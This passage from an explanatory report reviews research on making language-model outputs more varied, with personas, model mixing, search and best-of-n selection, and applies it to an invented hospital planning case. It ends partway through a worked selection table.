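The maker's name may be a poorer guide. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues had language models check 300 claims against fixed packets of evidence. In one arrangement, two models proposed findings with quotations, a program checked the quotations, and another model, the auditor, decided what each one established. The models came from three families, each a line of models that share a developer and much of their design.

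Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the decided verdicts more accurate, or more independent of the verdicts a single model reached alone. Between 77% and 81% of the decided verdicts were correct. The outcome depended mainly on which model was the auditor, and hardly at all on which models proposed the findings.

A much simpler method, using the same evidence, was to run one small model on each packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take a majority vote. This got 196 claims right, compared with 186 for a single reading. Every model received the same passages, which may be why changing families added so little. The study covers only four open-weight models, so other combinations might still help.

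These results give the managers a reason to test particular models before relying on a mix. They could ask each model 100 questions about the hospital's past, such as whether waits exceeded four hours on a given day, without giving it access to the answers. Suppose two models each get 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four of the same questions. If both are wrong on 15, the correlation is (0.15 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.69, and the pair counts as about 1.2 independent models. With only six shared errors, it would count as about 1.8. Questions about past waits don't test planning directly, but they could reveal that two models misread the department in the same way.

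### Different models in one planning search

The managers can ask several models for complete plans or have them take turns on a single plan. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) has models take turns within Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a plan step by step. At each point, the search tries several next steps, estimates how well each will turn out, and explores the promising ones further. Earlier systems usually asked the same model for every step, and its proposals were often nearly identical.

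SYMPHONY chooses a model for each request by calculating a priority for every model in its pool:

priority = average score so far + α × √(ln(total requests) / (requests to this model + 1))

The second term gives a bonus to models that the system has rarely used, and α sets its size. After 100 requests, a model that has received nine gets a bonus of 0.68α, and one that has received 80 gets 0.24α. The system therefore sends more requests to successful models but still uses the others. When an attempt fails, one model writes a short note on what went wrong, which all the models receive. The system also gives less weight to a model's estimate of a step when the model reports low confidence.

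Zhu and colleagues tested a small version with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and a large version with GPT-4, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were answering questions that need several facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), buying the right product in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and writing short Python programs (MBPP). The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly.

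| Task | Best earlier system | SYMPHONY, small | SYMPHONY, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| WebShop | 50% | 56% | 72% |
| MBPP | 91.8% | 92.7% | 96.5% |

These gains can't all be credited to mixing models. Most of the earlier systems used GPT-4 alone, so the large version may have gained from adding stronger models as well as different ones. The search method also matters. Without the rule for choosing models, the small version's score on HotpotQA fell from 59% to 51%, and without the shared notes it fell to 45%.

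A comparison within the small version gives better evidence about variety. The search generated four possible next steps at each point. On the programming task, all four were different less than 20% of the time with a single model and more than 80% of the time with all three. Accuracy also rose. Raising the temperature made little difference. However, steps seem to count as different unless they are identical, so the count may include programs that differ only in wording.

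SYMPHONY's tasks also give much clearer feedback than a hospital does. In HotpotQA, the system learned immediately whether an answer was right. A search for a hospital plan would have to rely on a model's estimate of how good each step is, and models with correlated errors could all favour the same bad step. Mixing models is still a sensible way to get more varied proposals, as it was in Donaghy and Rastogi's Core War experiment.

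### What to vary

Switching to a model from a different maker usually means some change in training data, post-training and architecture at once, which makes it the easiest change for the hospital's managers. It reduced shared wrong answers somewhat in Kim and colleagues' data but made no difference to the fact-checkers. It is also difficult to tell whether the change in data, post-training or architecture matters most.

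The most direct estimate is for architecture, at 8 points in the Hugging Face data. But models with the same architecture often share other features, such as a common ancestor, so architecture itself may account for less than the full 8 points. Most leading models use the same basic design, the transformer, so managers have little choice of architecture.

Different training data is a more plausible source of different blind spots, since a model trained mostly on text about triage will tend to propose triage. Spiro lists overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes of the shared forecasting errors, but doesn't separate their effects. The closest evidence comes from pairing human-written programs with model-written ones, though people differ from models in much more than what they have read. If the managers can't find a model with clearly different training,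 they could ask a ward nurse to write one of the plans.

The case for varying post-training is weaker still. Karouzos and colleagues showed that post-training can remove much of a model's variety, which suggests that a model with different post-training might keep different plans. But they tracked variety within one model and did not test whether two differently trained models make different mistakes.

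Of the four, managers fully control only the evidence supplied to each model. Giving each planner different records could create the case in Littlewood and Miller's formula where problems that are hard for one model are easy for another. For example, a planner given the discharge times could easily infer that beds stay full until late afternoon.

None of the experiments with AI models described here measured how much giving planners different records reduces shared errors, so for now the case for doing so rests mainly on the formula. Each planner may also blame whatever its own records happen to show, so the managers should check each plan against the records its planner did not see.

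## How much of human variety these techniques recover

Most experiments test only one or two techniques, so it is hard to tell how close any of them comes to matching the variety of a human crowd. Three studies from 2026 compared several techniques with people doing the same task. The tasks were generating product ideas, computer programs and metaphors, and the best results ranged from about 70% of human variety to nearly all of it. These results differ because of the tasks, the techniques and how each team calculated its figure.

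### Product ideas

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked for products that college students would buy for less than $50. Their human baseline was a pool of ideas that 50 business students had proposed for a course in 2021, before chatbots were common. The researchers compared sets of 100 ideas by the average embedding distance between the ideas in each set.

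The researchers tested most of the techniques on GPT-4o. In each of the 20 persona sessions, the model answered as a different student, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Other sessions set a random constraint, such as a product that folds flat into an envelope, or began with an unrelated Shakespeare sonnet. The researchers also gave the model students' ideas and asked it to solve the same problems in a different way. The last two columns below are derived from the scores.

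| Source of the 100 ideas | Variety score | Share of human score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Four makers' models, pooled | 0.763 | 99% | 89% |
| Random personas | 0.757 | 98% | 83% |
| Problems chosen by students | 0.739 | 96% | 64% |
| Random constraints | 0.735 | 95% | 60% |
| Draft-then-revise | 0.698 | 90% | 20% |
| Random sonnets | 0.686 | 89% | 7% |
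| GPT-4o by default | 0.679 | 88% | 0% |
| "Make it bolder", twice | 0.575 | 74% | −111% |
| One idea per separate session | 0.452 | 58% | −241% |

Personas close (0.757 − 0.679) / (0.773 − 0.679), or 83%, of the gap. A negative figure means the technique made the ideas more alike than the default did.

Percentages of the human score make every technique look more effective than it is, because GPT-4o reaches 88% with no technique at all. Draft-then-revise reaches 90%, which removes only a fifth of the difference between the model and the students. Repetitive sets can also get a substantial score on this scale. OpenAI's o3-mini repeatedly proposed desk organisers and still scored 0.495, or 64% of the human figure.

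The percentage of the gap closed is imprecise because the whole gap is only 0.094 and each score has a margin of error of about 0.009, enough to move the result by ten percentage points. A second comparison used all 200 student ideas in the study instead of 100. The students scored 0.779 and the personas 0.750, so personas closed 71% of the gap from the same default score.

Differences in wording can also inflate the variety measured with embeddings, so the researchers had a model rewrite the students' ideas and those of the original GPT-4 in one plain style. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, which suggests that most of it came from the products themselves.

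### The choice of default

GPT-4o's default ideas already used the list technique, because it wrote them in batches of 100. When it wrote each idea in a fresh session, with no persona and no earlier ideas in view, the score fell to 0.452. The managers in the invented hospital case used a similar method when they ran one prompt five times.

If 0.452 is the default, asking for a batch of plans in one conversation closes 71% of the gap, and adding personas raises that to 95%. Managers who start from separate runs therefore have more to gain than the table shows.

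The gain from pooling also depends on which single model the pool is compared with. The pool drew equally on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and its score was not significantly different from the students'. GPT-4o, the default in the table, was not in the pool. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756 alone, so adding the other three models gained only 0.007. The pool closed 41% of the gap between its best member and the students, and 73% of the gap for its average member. Pooling therefore helps most when nobody knows which model is the most varied.

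The choice of model may also explain why draft-then-revise once looked much better. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) tried 35 prompts on the same product task. The average similarity between ideas was 0.377 with the basic prompt, 0.255 with draft-then-revise and 0.243 for students, so the technique seemed to close 91% of the gap with students. But the basic prompt ran on the original GPT-4 and draft-then-revise on an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. In the 2026 study, a later version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.244 with no special technique, so most of the improvement may have come from the model.

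Meincke and colleagues also ran both prompts on the same early Turbo model for about 1,200 ideas. They estimated from the rate of repetition that the basic prompt could yield about 3,700 distinct ideas and draft-then-revise about 4,700. The advantage was clearest between 100 and 500 ideas and disappeared after about 750. This gain is useful to someone who needs a few hundred ideas, but it is smaller than one would expect from the 91% figure.

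### Which personas and constraints helped

In the 2024 study, telling GPT-4 to think like Steve Jobs lowered the similarity among its ideas from 0.377 to 0.368, which closed about 7% of the gap with human variety. The 2026 personas probably did better because they changed from session to session. Using one persona for the whole set gives every idea the same starting point, however unusual the persona is.

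Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether more unusual personas work better. Ideas varied least with personas of near-identical business students and most with a mixed group of student personas. Falconer and yo-yo champion personas did about as well as the mixed group. Time traveller and sentient cloud personas did worse because their ideas, though further from the human ones, were similar to one another.

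The best constraints were extreme but possible, such as a product that works at the summit of Mount Everest. They closed about 82% of the gap in the comparison with all 200 student ideas. Impossible constraints, such as a product made of solidified moonlight, did less well. For the hospital, "the plan must work with no extra staff" is therefore a better constraint to try than "the plan must work without a building".

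The instruction "Make it bolder" failed for a similar reason. GPT-4o rewrote 100 ideas twice and added the same supposedly bold features to many of them, especially scents. An instruction that pushes every draft in the same direction can make the drafts more alike, even if it asks for boldness.

### Where personas backfired

Random personas did not succeed with every set of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from four studies, including a 2024 study of business ideas for a circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of throwing them away. That study had 54 ideas from humans and 30 from GPT-4 under each prompt, and the researchers measured the problems and the proposed solutions separately.

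Random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. In one, the average similarity of the problems was 0.254 for people, 0.465 for GPT-4 without a persona and 0.560 with random personas. The random personas therefore widened the gap between GPT-4 and people by 45%, and in the other three comparisons they widened it by 18% to 38%. Expert personas changed little.

The researchers do not explain why this conflicts with their own result. The older model and the small sets may have contributed. The personas may also have suited the tasks differently, since a student persona is obviously relevant to products for students, while a random person may have little to add about industrial waste. Whatever the cause, the 83% from the product study does not hold for personas in general.

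### A thousand ideas instead of a hundred

A manager can also keep the same prompt and ask for far more ideas. To test this, Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711.

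The researchers describe this as almost reaching human-level coverage. In one sense that is fair, because the student ideas are about that far from each other. The links in the shortest network joining all of them have an average length of 0.481. But two ideas at that distance are usually different products. For example, Meincke and colleagues cite a charging wristband and a storage belt, which are 0.45 apart on the same kind of embedding. A thousand ideas therefore come close to most student ideas but do not necessarily include them.

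Generating a large number of options works better for short ideas than for full plans. A hospital manager could skim 1,000 one-sentence plans in a day or have a model group them, but nobody would read 1,000 full plans.

### Computer programs

By default, models fall much further behind people when they write programs. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan compared equal numbers of solutions from models and people. The most varied of 24 models had a Vendi score of 4.18, or 31% of the human score of 13.29.

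They then tested three techniques on open-weight models: a higher temperature, verbalized sampling and further requests in the same conversation. Each further request asked for a fundamentally different approach, such as a different data structure or a different argument for why the program is correct, and each conversation produced five solutions. The table shows the scores for Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the three models, calculated from equal numbers of correct solutions by the model and by people. The human score varies slightly because the model solved a somewhat different set of problems under each technique.

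| Technique | Model | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (temperature 0.8) | 4.14 | 13.15 | 0% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 4.58 | 13.16 | 5% |
| Verbalized sampling | 7.45 | 13.01 | 37% |
| Further requests | 8.83 | 13.31 | 51% |

On 412 problems for which the model and people both had at least 25 correct solutions, further requests raised the model's score to 70.5% of the human score. This ratio is also higher than the share of the gap closed, but it overstates the technique's effect less than the ratios in the product study do, because the default score here is about 31% of the human score instead of 88%.

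Weaker models gained less. Further requests closed roughly 28% of the gap for Gemma-4-E4B and 20% for Phi-4.

Pooling models did worse than good prompting on this task. Solutions drawn from all 24 models under the default prompt scored 6.69, below the 8.83 that Gemma-4-31B reached alone with further requests. Pooling three models that all used a diversifying prompt raised the score only to 9.53, at about three times the cost. This seems to be because the models tend to prefer the same approach, usually the one most popular with people. Across problems, the correlation between the models' preferences and people's was 0.695.

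A Vendi score doesn't measure whether a model's solutions are the kinds people use, so Jangra and Muresan picked two different human solutions to each problem and checked whether ten solutions from Gemma-4-31B included both approaches. When the two differed in general approach, the model covered both on 28% of problems by default and on 61% with further requests, while ten other human solutions covered both on 70%. When the two differed only in how they stored data, the model covered both on 23% of problems with further requests, compared with 80% for the human solutions.

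The models could produce some of the missing approaches when told to, but not reliably. Without instructions, 15% of their solutions matched the approach they did not normally choose, compared with 35% when the prompt named that approach. Naming an approach may work better for plans than for programs, because a program has to be correct as well as different, while a model can easily write about discharges in a plan if the prompt mentions them.

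This study's human baseline may be unusually high. The researchers kept only problems with at least two clearly different human solutions. They then cut a median of 185 submissions per problem to a much smaller set, mostly by choosing submissions that were very different from one another. The human pools seem to come from that smaller set, which would make them more varied than a random sample of programmers' work.

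### Metaphors

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested personas more directly, by building them from real people. They asked 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, for metaphors about four experiences, such as the most boring class they had ever taken. Each answer began "It feels like". Some writers worked without AI, some received five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, and some wrote their own metaphor and received help only with explaining it.

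The researchers then gave three models a persona for every writer, based on details such as age, education, income, politics and first language. The models used each persona to write a metaphor for each of the same four experiences. To measure variety, the researchers calculated how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic.

Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the pool from people who had received AI suggestions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the variety of people working without AI.

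That figure applies to answers in English at the default temperature, and two changes raised it. When some non-native-speaker personas wrote in their first language and then translated their answers, Claude's average similarity fell to 0.528, compared with about 0.41 for people without AI. That is about 80% of human variety. At higher temperatures, similarity levelled off at around 0.50, or about 85% of human variety. GPT-4o mini recovered more at a temperature of 2.0, but about one word in seven was gibberish and more than a quarter of its answers broke the required format.

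Writing in other languages closed about a fifth of the gap for Claude and a third for GPT-4o mini. The study has no comparable figure for personas, because all the simulated pools used them.

Dong and Yakura conclude that the shortfall is a structural constraint, not something that better prompting might fix. Their evidence is strong for the three things they changed, the model, the language and the temperature. But each persona answered each topic once, without seeing what the others had written. They did not test the technique that helped most with programs, which was showing the model its earlier answers and asking for something different. Their design is closer to the separate sessions that did so badly with product ideas, except that it adds personas.

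The human pools suggest that having people supply the initial idea also helps keep variety. Writers who received suggested metaphors produced a more uniform pool than those without AI, with an average similarity of about 0.45, while writers who received help only with the explanation lost almost no variety. In the product study, GPT-4o closed 64% of the gap when students chose the problems. At the hospital, a ward nurse could supply the idea in one sentence and the model could write it up.

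### Does prompting recover only a little?

Some techniques recover little of human variety. A higher temperature closed 5% of the gap between AI and human variety in programming, and GPT-4o's product ideas often became nonsensical above a temperature of 1.0. Random sonnets and a single famous persona also did little. But varied personas closed most of the gap in product ideas, and further requests closed about half of it in programming. Deng and colleagues got more variety than their human group by combining personas with draft-then-revise. The techniques that worked either gave each session its own starting point or showed the model what it had already written.

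The share of the gap between AI and human variety that a technique closes can depend on how variety is measured, even with the same model. Draft-then-revise with GPT-4o closed 20% of the gap for student products, measured by embeddings, and about 60% in Deng's second fitness experiment, where the researchers counted category combinations. The products and the human groups also differed, so the measure can't explain the whole difference, but reading only one of these studies would give the wrong idea of how reliable the technique is.

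All three studies also use the more demanding baseline of people who mostly worked alone. So even if prompting recovers little of a crowd's variety, a well-prompted model could still match the hospital's own planning group.

Results from newer models are inconclusive because the models differ so much from one another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four of them 80 competition math problems and asked for several different strategies in one reply. They had sorted human solutions from the website Art of Problem Solving into 217 strategies. They counted two solutions as different only if the decisive step in the reasoning differed, so rewording or reordering an argument did not make it a new strategy.

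A model that gives one correct solution to each problem covers 80 strategies, so 80 can serve as the default.

| Model | Valid strategies | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 22% |

The same request closed more than three times as much of the gap for one model as for another. Together, the models also found 50 valid strategies that were missing from the human set, so the counts overstate how much of that set each model recovered. When Yang and colleagues ran 20 of the problems three times, the best model found 39 of the 55 human strategies (71%), and each further run added less.

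This is the strongest evidence against the claim, because it uses recent models and counts strategies instead of wording. It also partly supports the claim, since even the best model missed more than a quarter of the strategies people had found. Overall, the evidence suggests that a good prompt can recover half or more of the missing variety on some tasks, while a poor one recovers almost none or reduces variety further.

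### From short ideas to whole plans

None of the three main studies tests full real-world plans. The product ideas were paragraphs of 40 to 80 words and the metaphors were single lines. The programs were complete pieces of work, but a computer could check them in seconds.

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closer to the hospital's task in *IDEAFix*. They wrote 81 short briefs, of which 26 ask for strategies and 14 for procedures, such as promoting diversity in a university. Five models answered them with 25 different prompts, some based on established creativity methods. The researchers report that simple prompts telling the model to go beyond obvious answers increased novelty more than the elaborate methods did, but models from different makers still converged on similar ideas.

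The researchers measured novelty against the models' own answers to plain prompts, not against people's answers, so their results can't show how much human variety the prompts recover. Each idea was also at most two sentences long, so the results don't show whether the ideas would stay different once a model wrote them out in full. For example, "Free beds before noon" and "speed up admissions" look different, but a model could expand both into a plan with the same nurse, fast lane and screen.

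Of the data with a human baseline, the circular-economy ideas are probably the most like plans. The gap in variety between people and GPT-4 was wide, and random personas widened it. Newer models may do better, but the fact that personas closed 83% of the gap for student products is not enough reason for the managers to expect the same for plans.

The managers can measure the gap on a small scale. Ten members of staff each write a one-sentence plan without consulting one another, and the managers collect ten more plans from separate default runs and ten from sessions with different personas. Someone who doesn't know where each plan came from then sorts all 30 into the four categories from earlier: sorting at the door, ward beds, staff hours and arrivals. If the staff plans cover all four categories, the default plans cover one and the persona plans cover three, then using personas has closed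 (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 67%, of the gap.

With only four categories, one plan can move that figure by 33 points, so the managers should repeat the test before relying on it. Knowing which category the personas missed would be more useful, since the managers could then ask a planner for it directly.

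## What variety costs in quality and how to assemble the final set

A technique can close most of the gap in variety and still lower the plans' average quality. But the managers will carry out only one plan, so the best plan matters more to them than the average. They can use a simple formula to calculate how much average quality they can give up before the best plan gets worse too.

### The best of n plans

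Suppose that plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. Plans from one planner tend to do well or badly together. If full wards cause the delay, for example, every triage plan fails. The quality of plan i therefore has a part that all the plans share and a part of its own:

quality of plan i = μ + σ × (√ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ)

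Z₀ and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. The square roots keep each plan's spread at σ and make the correlation between any two plans equal to ρ.

Z₀ raises or lowers all the plans together, so the best plan is simply the one with the largest Zᵢ. Since Z₀ is zero on average:

expected quality of the best plan = μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × mₙ

Here mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, about 1.16 for five plans and 1.54 for ten. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) derives the same result for a researcher who tries many related analyses and reports the largest estimate. The researcher's gain is pure error because it comes from chance, while the managers' gain is real because some plans are better than others.

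With ten plans, a spread of 10 points and a correlation of 0.75, the best plan is on average 10 × 0.5 × 1.54, or 7.7 points, above the mean. If a technique cuts the correlation to 0.5, the best plan is on average 10 × 0.707 × 1.54, or 10.9 points, above the mean. The gain is 3.2 points, so if the technique lowers average quality by more than that, the best plan will be worse on average. With five plans, the threshold is 2.4 points.

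The correlation of 0.75 is an assumption, though it is close to the 0.77 that Spiro found between three models' forecasting errors. It is the correlation between how well the plans would work, not the similarity of their texts. A persona that changes only a plan's voice does not change this correlation, so no benefit offsets any loss of quality.

There are two other ways to improve the best plan in the set. One is to draw more plans from the plain prompt. At a correlation of 0.75, it takes about 42 plans to match ten plans at 0.5. The extra drafts are easy to generate, but someone has to evaluate them. The other is to widen the spread in plan quality. If the correlation stays at 0.75 but the spread rises from 10 to 13 points, the best of ten plans improves by 2.3 points. A technique that produces many poor drafts and a few excellent ones can therefore be worth using.

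### When the evaluator makes mistakes

So far the managers always recognise the best plan. Suppose instead that they choose the plan with the highest score, and that the scores have a correlation of r with the true differences in quality within the set. Then:

expected quality of the chosen plan = μ + r × σ × √(1 − ρ) × mₙ

Biau finds the same scaling when a researcher selects on one quantity and reports another. If r is 0.5, the chosen plan is 3.8 points above the mean when the correlation between plans is 0.75, and 5.4 points above when it is 0.5. The drop in average quality that would cancel the gain from variety falls by half, from 3.2 points to 1.6. If the evaluator's scores are unrelated to quality, variety gives no benefit to offset any drop in the average.

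Language models are often the evaluators, and Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how well they choose. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings, but much of that agreement was about which prompts had received good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing GPT-5's top-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

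Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 prompts. Their correlations within a prompt ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, and they captured between 19% and 69% of the possible improvement. For each judge, the two figures were within six points of each other, as the formula predicts.

GPT-5 struggled partly because it gave the same score to about two thirds of the pairs it had to tell apart. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking directly which was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured share from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison did not reliably help with sets of four when computation was fixed, but it is still worth trying when two or three plans remain and their scores are close.

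An imperfect evaluator also overrates its own choice. If the scores vary as much as true quality does, and there are ten plans with a correlation of 0.5 between plans and an r of 0.5, the winner scores on average 10.9 points above the mean, but its true quality is only 5.4 points above. Biau's remedy is to evaluate the selected analysis on fresh data. The managers can do something similar by asking someone who took no part in the selection to rate the winner again.

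### The mixture-of-agents dispute

Researchers disagree about whether mixing models is worth the loss in average quality. The dispute began with Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. They had several models answer the same request and another model, the aggregator, combine the answers into one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer, a mixture of open models scored 65.1% and GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

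*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept the aggregator but replaced the six different models with six samples from the strongest one. The score rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. The strongest model scored 53.1% on its own and the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so using different models had meant replacing five of the strongest model's drafts with weaker ones.

They also tested more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures on general knowledge, code and mathematics. Higher average model accuracy and more varied answers, as measured by the Vendi score, both predicted better results. But a one-standard-deviation rise in accuracy predicted 1.4 to 3.2 times as much improvement as a one-standard-deviation rise in the Vendi score.

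Mixing did better when the models were about equally good. In one general-knowledge test, Li and colleagues combined 30 samples from one model, then added a second model. The result rose by about 2 points when the second model was similarly accurate, but fell by more than 1.5 points when it was 5% less accurate. Mixing also did better when each of three models was best at a different task and nobody knew which task a question came from, but the two best mixtures gained only 0.17 and 0.35 points.

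In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) reply to both earlier studies by focusing on the aggregator rather than the models. They point out that those studies blended the answers, which can lose an outstanding one. They gave teams of three models 42 tasks, including policy questions and software design, and compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the two answers were equally good.

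| Team | Final answer | Win rate | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges choose one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges choose one | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Team members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model blends all three | 0.179 | 0.312 |

In the first column of results, the judges rated answers they had chosen themselves, so they probably overrated them. The mixed team's lead was about two thirds smaller when judges who had taken no part in the choice did the rating. These judges still preferred the mixed team's chosen answer to a blended one by a wide margin.

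Maryanskyy and colleagues also work out how good the evaluator has to be for a mixed team to beat the best single model:

threshold = (best model's average − team's average) / (expected best of the team − team's average)

If the best model's plans average 70 points, the mixed team's plans average 66 and the best plan in the mixed set averages 76, the threshold is (70 − 66) / (76 − 66), or 40%. The evaluator must capture at least that share of the difference between a random choice and a perfect one. Landesberg measured the same quantity for five judges. In a pilot with eight tasks, the estimated threshold was 57%, and only one of those judges captured more than that. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many AI evaluators are too weak for mixing to improve the chosen plan.

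The threshold is correct only if copies of one model produce equally good plans. The independent judges rated all the Opus copies as ties, but copies can differ more on other tasks. When they do, selecting the best copy also improves the single model's result, so the threshold is higher.

Weak drafts also affect choosing and blending differently. When Maryanskyy and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Claude Haiku, the mixed team's win rate rose from 0.810 to 0.929, or from 0.611 to 0.726 with independent judges. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a system that blends answers, where adding two small models to three large ones lowered the score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 70.1% to 67.5%. A model that blends drafts may copy mistakes from a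 bad one, which an evaluator choosing a single plan can ignore. The managers should therefore choose from the drafts before combining any.

### A right answer that nobody picks

Results can depend heavily on how the final answer is chosen. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. When models were wrong on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often confirmed a shared mistake.

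The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so the vote closed 41% of the gap between choosing one of their answers at random and choosing perfectly among them. It would have had to close 67% of the gap to match Gemini.

The 98.4% is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models' combined knowledge includes the answer. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing independently would pick the right one 98.7% of the time. A wide set of answers is useful to a lawyer who can look up the statute, but someone who can't check them would do better to ask the best model.

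Hospital managers are somewhere in between. They can't look up the right plan, but they can check a plan's assumptions against their own records, so a varied set is more useful to them than to an evaluator who only reads the drafts.

### The assembly procedure

The managers can put a set together in seven steps:

1. Fix the yardstick: how to rate quality, which descriptors count as a difference, and what makes a plan infeasible.
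2. Draft plans with two or more techniques.
3. Remove the infeasible plans.
4. Merge duplicates, keeping the best version of each.
5. Select greedily for quality and distance.
6. Add a draft written by a person.
7. Compare the set with a control drawn from one plain prompt.

Whoever assembles the final set should choose the measure before seeing the drafts, so that the drafts can't influence the choice. The measure should give the quality of the best plan priority over the set's total score, because many weak plans can add up to a high total even if none is worth carrying out. The coverage measure of Liu and colleagues is such a total. On real chatbot prompts, the model that scored highest on it was one of the smallest they tested. It gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, but their average quality was only 3.0 out of 10.

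Using two techniques is better than using one because they tend to fail in different ways. Giving several agents the same prompt may add nothing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found no benefit from doing this in the cooperative card game Hanabi, because the agents often chose the same move. In five-player games, agents with different roles scored about one point more than the best of five identical ones.

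Using several models is not always better than picking a good one. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) measured how much the works cited by different models overlap beyond a baseline. Mixing 11 models equally removed 28% of the average model's excess overlap, while using only the most varied model removed 40%. Liu and colleagues found that splitting the answers between the two best models raised coverage from 23.8% to 25.6% on one set of prompts but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on another. Choosing the best model for each prompt would have given 33.0% and 59.6% on those two sets. The managers could try a few models on one-sentence plans before choosing which should write the full drafts.

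The planners should not read one another's plans while drafting. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested teams of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini on optimisation problems that a program could score. After the models read each other's full solutions, the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229. In three systems that shared solutions this way, sharing improved the results of teams of identical models but worsened those of mixed teams.

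Feedback did help when the fault was easy to find. When the task was to pack items without exceeding a weight limit, mixed teams that criticised each other's solutions produced a valid one in all ten runs, while identical models did so in two of ten. On a problem where rule violations were hard to spot, mixed teams produced no valid solutions in ten runs, while identical models succeeded in six of ten. A planner can therefore be told that its plan is over budget without seeing anyone else's plan.

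Infeasible plans have to be removed before the final set is selected, because a selection step that rewards distance between plans would otherwise favour plans that are unusual because they can't work. Classical planners do this with a cost limit that every plan in the set must meet.

To merge duplicates, Liu and colleagues go through the answers one at a time and keep each one only if it is not equivalent to one already kept. Starting with the highest-rated plan ensures that the best version survives. Their automatic equivalence test agreed with people on 79% of pairs in one sample and 88% in another, so the managers should check the merges themselves.

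### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds the set one plan at a time. It starts with the highest-rated plan and then repeatedly adds the plan with the highest value of:

quality + w × distance to the nearest plan already in the set

The weight w is the number of quality points that a complete difference is worth. Summing the distances instead could favour duplicates.

*Behaviour Planning*, by Abdelwahed and colleagues, describes a similar two-stage approach in classical planning. A planner first generates many plans within a cost limit, and a second program then picks a varied subset. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so researchers have used a greedy method that aims for a large total distance between the chosen plans. Abdelwahed and colleagues instead rule out each category as soon as the planner has produced a plan in it, so they don't need the second stage. With only a handful of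 plans, the managers could compare every possible set, but greedy selection is easier to explain because each plan is added for a stated reason.

### The procedure at the hospital

In the invented hospital case, the managers rate quality from 0 to 100 and use three descriptors: the part of the problem a plan addresses, who does the extra work, and the cost band. The distance between two plans is the share of descriptors on which they differ. A plan is infeasible if it costs more than £1 million a year or can't start within six months.

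Six personas each draft one plan in separate sessions, and repeated requests in a single conversation produce six more. The managers remove a plan for a new building and one that relies on a rehabilitation unit that has closed. Of the other ten, four are the same triage plan and two are the same discharge plan. Merging the duplicates leaves six plans.

The managers want four plans and set w to 30. The last three columns show each plan's value at the second, third and fourth choice.

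| Plan | Part of the problem | Extra work | Cost | Quality | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor at the door | Sorting at the door | Department staff | Medium | 72 | In set | In set | In set |
| Discharges before noon | Ward beds | Ward staff | Low | 70 | **100** | In set | In set |
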